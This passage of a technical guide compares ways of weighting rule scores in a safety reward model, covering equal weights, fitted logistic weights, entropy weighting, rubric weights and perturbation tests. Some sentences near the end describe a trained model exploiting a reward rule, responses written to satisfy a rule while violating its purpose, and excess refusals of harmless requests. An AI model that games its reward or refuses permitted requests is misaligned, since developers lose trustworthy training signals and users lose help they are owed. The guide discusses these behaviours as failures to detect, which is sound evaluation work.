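| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression did clearly better with 78 patients per measurement and slightly worse with nine students per measurement. Dawes puts the dividing line at about 15 to 20 cases per measurement. By that standard, ten rules need 150 to 200 labelled pairs. Several times that number would be safer, because a preference label records only which response was preferred and so carries less information than a grade.

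Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the total. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, and X + Y has a correlation of 0.95 with each of them.

Two totals with a correlation of 0.95 can still rank some pairs in opposite orders. If the totals are normally distributed with a correlation of $\rho$, the share of such pairs is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is 10% for a correlation of 0.95 and 20% for 0.80.

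The result also depends on how the measurements were chosen and scored. In these studies, people who knew the subject chose the measurements and knew whether a high value was good or bad, and the scores were standardised before being added. A long list of safety rules may include some that are irrelevant or that favour the worse response, and equal weights give those rules as much influence as the others.

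Duplicate criteria are another problem, as one of Dawes's own examples shows. In the 1970s, Denver's policymakers could not agree on how to weight three properties of police bullets: stopping power, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Two researchers proposed equal weights. The bullet this selected had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weighting gave two thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single property.

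### Weights fitted to preference pairs

With labelled pairs, a developer can fit the weights by regularised logistic regression. Let $d_{ik}$ be the chosen response's score on rule $k$ minus the rejected response's score, for pair $i$. The fit finds the non-negative weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k d_{ik}}\right) + \lambda \sum_k \left(w_k - w_k^0\right)^2.$$

The first sum is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second pulls each weight toward a default, $w_k^0$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. Using the same positive default for every rule keeps the weights nearly equal when labels are scarce. The defaults can also be proportional to the priorities from step 2. Either choice is better here than zero, which many programs use. The developer tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that works best on pairs left out of the fit.

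Suppose we fit two pass-or-fail rules separately, without the penalty, to 1,000 pairs. The first rule favours the chosen response 300 times, favours the rejected one 100 times, and ties 600 times, so its weight is ln(300/100), or 1.10. The second favours the chosen response 80 times, favours the rejected one 20 times, and ties 900 times, so its weight is ln(80/20), or 1.39. Ties don't affect the weight, but they leave fewer pairs to estimate it from, so the standard error is 0.12 for the first rule and 0.25 for the second. The penalty would pull the second weight closer to its default.

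For a rule against rare, severe violations, which separates very few pairs, the estimate would be worthless.

Once the responses have scores, a laptop can fit ten coefficients to 70,000 pairs in seconds. Yet *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* does not compare ENCORE with such a fit. The paper objects that learned weights need extra training data and that gating networks are hard to interpret. Neither objection applies well here, because the 70,000 pairs already had preference labels and ten fitted weights are as easy to read as ten entropy weights. The paper even includes a theorem about how such a fit would behave. Without this baseline, readers cannot tell how close ENCORE comes to the performance of weights fitted to the labels.

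Fitted weights have done well elsewhere. In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) scored shopping-related texts on 37 qualities and fitted non-negative weights to the preferences of people who work in retail. They fitted one set of weights for all 69 tasks, then a set for each category of task, and finally a set for each task. Category weights were penalized for moving away from the overall set, and task weights for moving away from their category's. On new queries, the task-level weights agreed with human preferences 88.96% of the time, compared with 85.15% for the overall set and 82.52% for equal weights. These figures are high partly because they kept only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous.

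A safety developer could replace the tasks with harm categories. A category with few labels would then keep weights close to the overall ones.

Fitting weights can't make up for a poor set of rules. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) applied a Bradley-Terry regression to rule sets from six sources, and the best cross-validated accuracy was only 70%. They also dropped rules that separated many pairs but favoured the preferred response only about half the time, as rules about length can. Dropping these rules raised the accuracy of judges using the rule set from 65.0% to 68.6%.

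### Searches, gating networks and learned layers

HelpSteer2 and its predecessor chose weights by searching for the combination that scored best on a benchmark. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* criticises this practice because it leaks test data and requires a large search. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 1,001 ways to divide the weight among five rules and 92,378 among ten.

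The main risk in trying many combinations of weights is picking one that scored well by luck. Computing time matters less, since the rule scores stay the same and only the sums change. With 740 test pairs and a true accuracy of 85%, measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points. If 1,001 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear about 4 points better than it was. Real combinations overlap, so the overestimate would be smaller, but ENCORE's lead over equal weights was only 3 points. Searching on one set of pairs and testing on another avoids this overestimate.

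ArmoRM, from 2024, used a gating network to adjust the weights for each input. This could help because privacy, for example, matters more in a question about a neighbour than in one about bread. But the network has far more parameters to fit than a single set of weights, and in ENCORE's main test it ranked only four more pairs correctly than equal weights did.

Fitting a curve to each score may be more useful than using weights that depend on all the inputs. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combined the scores of ten judges to predict preference ratings. A neural network explained 57.8% of the variance, and a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve to each judge's score and adds the results, explained 57.5%. Both were about 15% better than the best simple rule, while linear regression improved on it only modestly. A developer can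 also plot and inspect the additive model's curves.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, returned to a single linear layer but replaced written rules with features learned by a neural network. Their sparse autoencoder represents a language model's internal activity with a few active features from a very large set. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, trained on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can change the weight of one feature, such as one for attempts to bypass restrictions, without affecting the scores of responses in which it is inactive. However, GPT-4o wrote the features' descriptions from examples, so the developer should check that a feature matches its description before changing its weight.

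### Weights for criteria written prompt by prompt

A developer can't fit a separate weight for a criterion that appears in only one prompt's rubric (list of criteria). *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two conventions. One gives each type of criterion, such as "hard" or "soft", a fixed weight, and the other uses weights that come with the rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a trained model writes the criteria and their weights together. Of its 75,251 criteria, 21.9% have negative weights, which penalise particular errors or omissions.

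Yang and colleagues had a language model compare the criteria two at a time, using a method that Thomas Saaty developed for human decision-makers in the 1970s. If the model rates one criterion as more important than another regardless of which is presented first, that criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. For example, if the multiple is 3 and correctness beats both tone and formatting, which tie, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. When the answers conflict, the model reconsiders them, and the calculation finds the weights that fit the answers as closely as possible.

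With the same criteria and verdicts, average accuracy over six sets of preference pairs was 73.0% with equal weights, 73.2% with weights a model assigned directly, and 75.7% with weights from the comparisons. Yang and colleagues chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, which may have raised accuracy a little, although every multiple they tried from 2 upward worked well.

The method is less suitable for severe harms because it uses the same multiple whether one criterion matters slightly more than another or 500 times more. Weapon instructions and rudeness could therefore end up with similar weights. Swing weights record how much more one criterion matters than another.

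Other results for rubric weights are weaker. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent gain from reweighting the criteria or grouping them into a hierarchy. It concluded that the design of the criteria matters more.

Fan and colleagues compared equal weights with a benchmark's official rubric weights, using two judges and five ways of adding up the scores. The official weights ranked responses less accurately than equal weights in four of the ten settings. This is weak evidence on whether the official weights were right, because the "correct" ranking was based on the number of criteria each response satisfied, which already counts all criteria equally. Weights from a small trained network did better than equal weights in nine settings, by up to 5.2 points. Since the target was an equal count, these gains came from correcting for the judges'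 scoring and not from learning which criteria mattered.

### When entropy can stand in for labels

Entropy weights are a reasonable substitute when a developer has no preference labels for a task but has evidence from similar rules about whether accuracy rises or falls with spread. To get this evidence, the developer needs a related set of labelled pairs and should use the same judge that will rate the new responses. For each of the similar rules, the developer calculates the entropy of its ratings and its accuracy, counting ties as half right.

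With 20 rules, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 in either direction could easily be chance, and with 10 rules the threshold rises to 0.63. If the correlation is clearly negative, ENCORE's formula is a sensible choice. If it is weak, equal weights are safer, and if it is positive, ENCORE would move the weights in the wrong direction.

If the labelled pairs cover the same rules as the new task, it makes more sense to fit weights to those pairs and reuse the weights. Entropy weighting is most useful in the fairly narrow case where the rules themselves are new.

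The choice of weights also matters less than one would expect from the debate. Suppose the entropies of ten rules are spaced evenly from 0.5 to 2, measured with natural logarithms. At the default temperature, the largest ENCORE weight is 2.1 times the smallest. If the rules are uncorrelated and standardised, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.97 with an equally weighted one, and the two totals rank about 7% of pairs differently. If all the rules instead have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, that figure falls to about 2%.

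### Accuracy on new pairs

The first test is accuracy on preference pairs that were not used to choose the weights. All pairs for the same prompt should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test partly measures memorization. The developer should calculate accuracy for each harm category as well as overall.

If accuracy is low in one category, the next step is to check how well each rule alone predicts the preferences there. If any rule does this well, the problem is the weights. If none does, either the rules don't cover the hazard or the judge can't apply them, and new weights won't help. If accuracy is much higher on the fitting pairs than on the new ones, the model needs a larger $\lambda$ or fewer rules.

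The second test compares the weights with equal weights on the same pairs. Only the pairs on which the two disagree affect the result. Several combinations of gains and losses could produce ENCORE's lead of 22 pairs.

| Pairs only ENCORE gets right | Pairs only equal weights get right | Probability of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 60 | 38 | About 3% |
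| 100 | 78 | About 12% |

The accuracy figures are the same in all three rows, so readers cannot judge the gain from a paper that reports only accuracy. A developer whose weights do not beat equal weights on this test should use equal weights.

### Changing one weight at a time

A perturbation test measures how far a weight can move before a ranking changes. Suppose responses P and Q have these scores on a common scale.

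| Rule | Weight | P | Q | Contribution to P's lead | Change in weight that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.050 | +40% |
| Medical advice | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.035 | +57% |
| Stereotyping | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.105 | −19% |

P's total is 0.695 and Q's is 0.675, a lead of 0.020. To find the last column, divide the lead by the rule's contribution and reverse the sign. For stereotyping, this is −0.020/0.105, or −19%, so any weight below about 0.121 puts Q ahead if the other two weights stay the same. (Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 afterwards doesn't affect the order.)

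The stereotyping weight is the smallest, but it is the most critical here because P and Q differ most on that rule. A developer who set the privacy weight carefully and guessed the stereotyping weight would have put the effort into the less critical of the two.

The more uncertain a weight is, the more it should be varied in testing. The pass-or-fail rule has a fitted weight of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.25, so changes of up to 36% in either direction are plausible. For stated priorities, the developer can test the range of answers from different people, and for ENCORE, a range of temperatures.

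Across the test set, the developer counts how many pairs change order and whether each change is an improvement. Suppose raising one weight by 20% reverses 30 pairs, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, so the labels can't be used to choose between the two values, even though the choice decides 30 comparisons. People should then set the weight according to priorities. If most of the reversals are from right to wrong, the weight matters and more labels should be collected to set it. If hardly any pairs change order, its exact value is unimportant.

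Published tests of this kind can be too easy to pass. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) recalculated its overall scores under four alternative weightings. The order of the agents stayed the same, and every average changed by less than 1.5 points. But the test compared only three agents. Averages over many tasks can also stay nearly the same while individual comparisons reverse, and a reward used in training acts on those individual comparisons.

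### Removing one rule at a time

Dropping a rule is the most extreme way to perturb its weight, and it tests the rule as well as the weight. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) measures how often a rule separates two responses (coverage), how often it is right when it does (precision), and how much it adds to the accuracy of the full set (contribution).

A rule with high coverage and a precision near 50% is mostly noise or irrelevant to the preferences, and accuracy may rise without it. A precision well below 50% suggests that someone reversed the scale or that annotators reward the opposite quality. A rule with high precision but no contribution usually measures the same thing as another rule. The developer should then also test accuracy with both rules removed, because removing only one may have no effect even if the quality they share is essential.

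A low contribution is no reason to remove a rule against rare, severe violations.

### Testing the trained model

A reward that ranks responses more accurately doesn't always train a better model. Fan and colleagues compared raw scores from a judge with the same scores converted to probabilities. On a set of ranked responses, the raw scores put 93.4% of pairs in the right order and the probabilities 93.2%. But when the same judge supplied the rewards for training, the model trained on raw scores averaged 45.8 on a writing benchmark over three runs, and the model trained on probabilities averaged 48.5. A third method, which limits extreme scores, ranked 94.0% of pairs correctly and produced a model that scored 52.2.

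The benefit of a weighting method can also depend on the model being trained. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 57.4 when trained with the SAW weighting method and 54.8 when the judge gave each response one overall score. Qwen2.5-7B scored lower with SAW (36.3) than with the single overall score (38.3).

The importance comparisons of Yang and colleagues gave more consistent results. They trained three models and measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers over a fixed set of answers, after adjusting for length. For the smallest model, this rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the importance comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, and the benchmarks test general helpfulness, not safety.

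For a safety reward, the developer should train a small model with the new weights and another with equal weights, using several random seeds for each. The comparison should cover the rate of harmful responses in each category, refusals of harmless requests, and the average score on every rule. A judge that was not used in training should grade the responses.

If the reward rises while the independent judge's ratings fall, the model is exploiting a rule, and the average score on each rule will usually show which one. More refusals of harmless requests suggest that the safety rules have too much influence relative to helpfulness. If the model barely improves despite an accurate reward, its responses may be receiving nearly identical rewards.

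A check that takes fewer resources can find some of these failures before training. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses designed to score well on a rule while violating its purpose, and a second model verify the violations. After they rewrote the rules, for example by adding cases that should not earn credit, the share of successful attempts fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement among judges hardly changed. When responses can exploit a rule this way, its wording needs fixing, because lowering its weight also reduces the reward for responses that truly comply.

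### Which weights to use

| Situation | Weighting rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing should offset a violation | No weight: use a gate or a limit |
| Harms differ greatly in severity, and people can state priorities | Swing weights |
| No labels, but every rule is relevant and its direction is known | Equal weights on standardised scores, after merging duplicates |
| Fewer than about 20 labelled pairs per rule | Equal weights, with the labels used only to check each rule's direction |
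| Hundreds or thousands of labelled pairs | Regularised logistic regression, pulled toward equal or stated weights |
| Plenty of labels overall, but few in some harm categories | Fitted weights for each category, pulled toward the overall set |
| Many thousands of labels, and priorities that vary by prompt | A gating network, if it beats fitted weights on new pairs |
| New rules without labels, and clear evidence that accuracy falls with entropy on similar rules | ENCORE, at its default temperature or higher |
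| Criteria written for each prompt | Importance comparisons, or equal weights if those don't help |
| A fixed set of options and no outcome to predict | Swing weights, or equal weights if nobody can state priorities |
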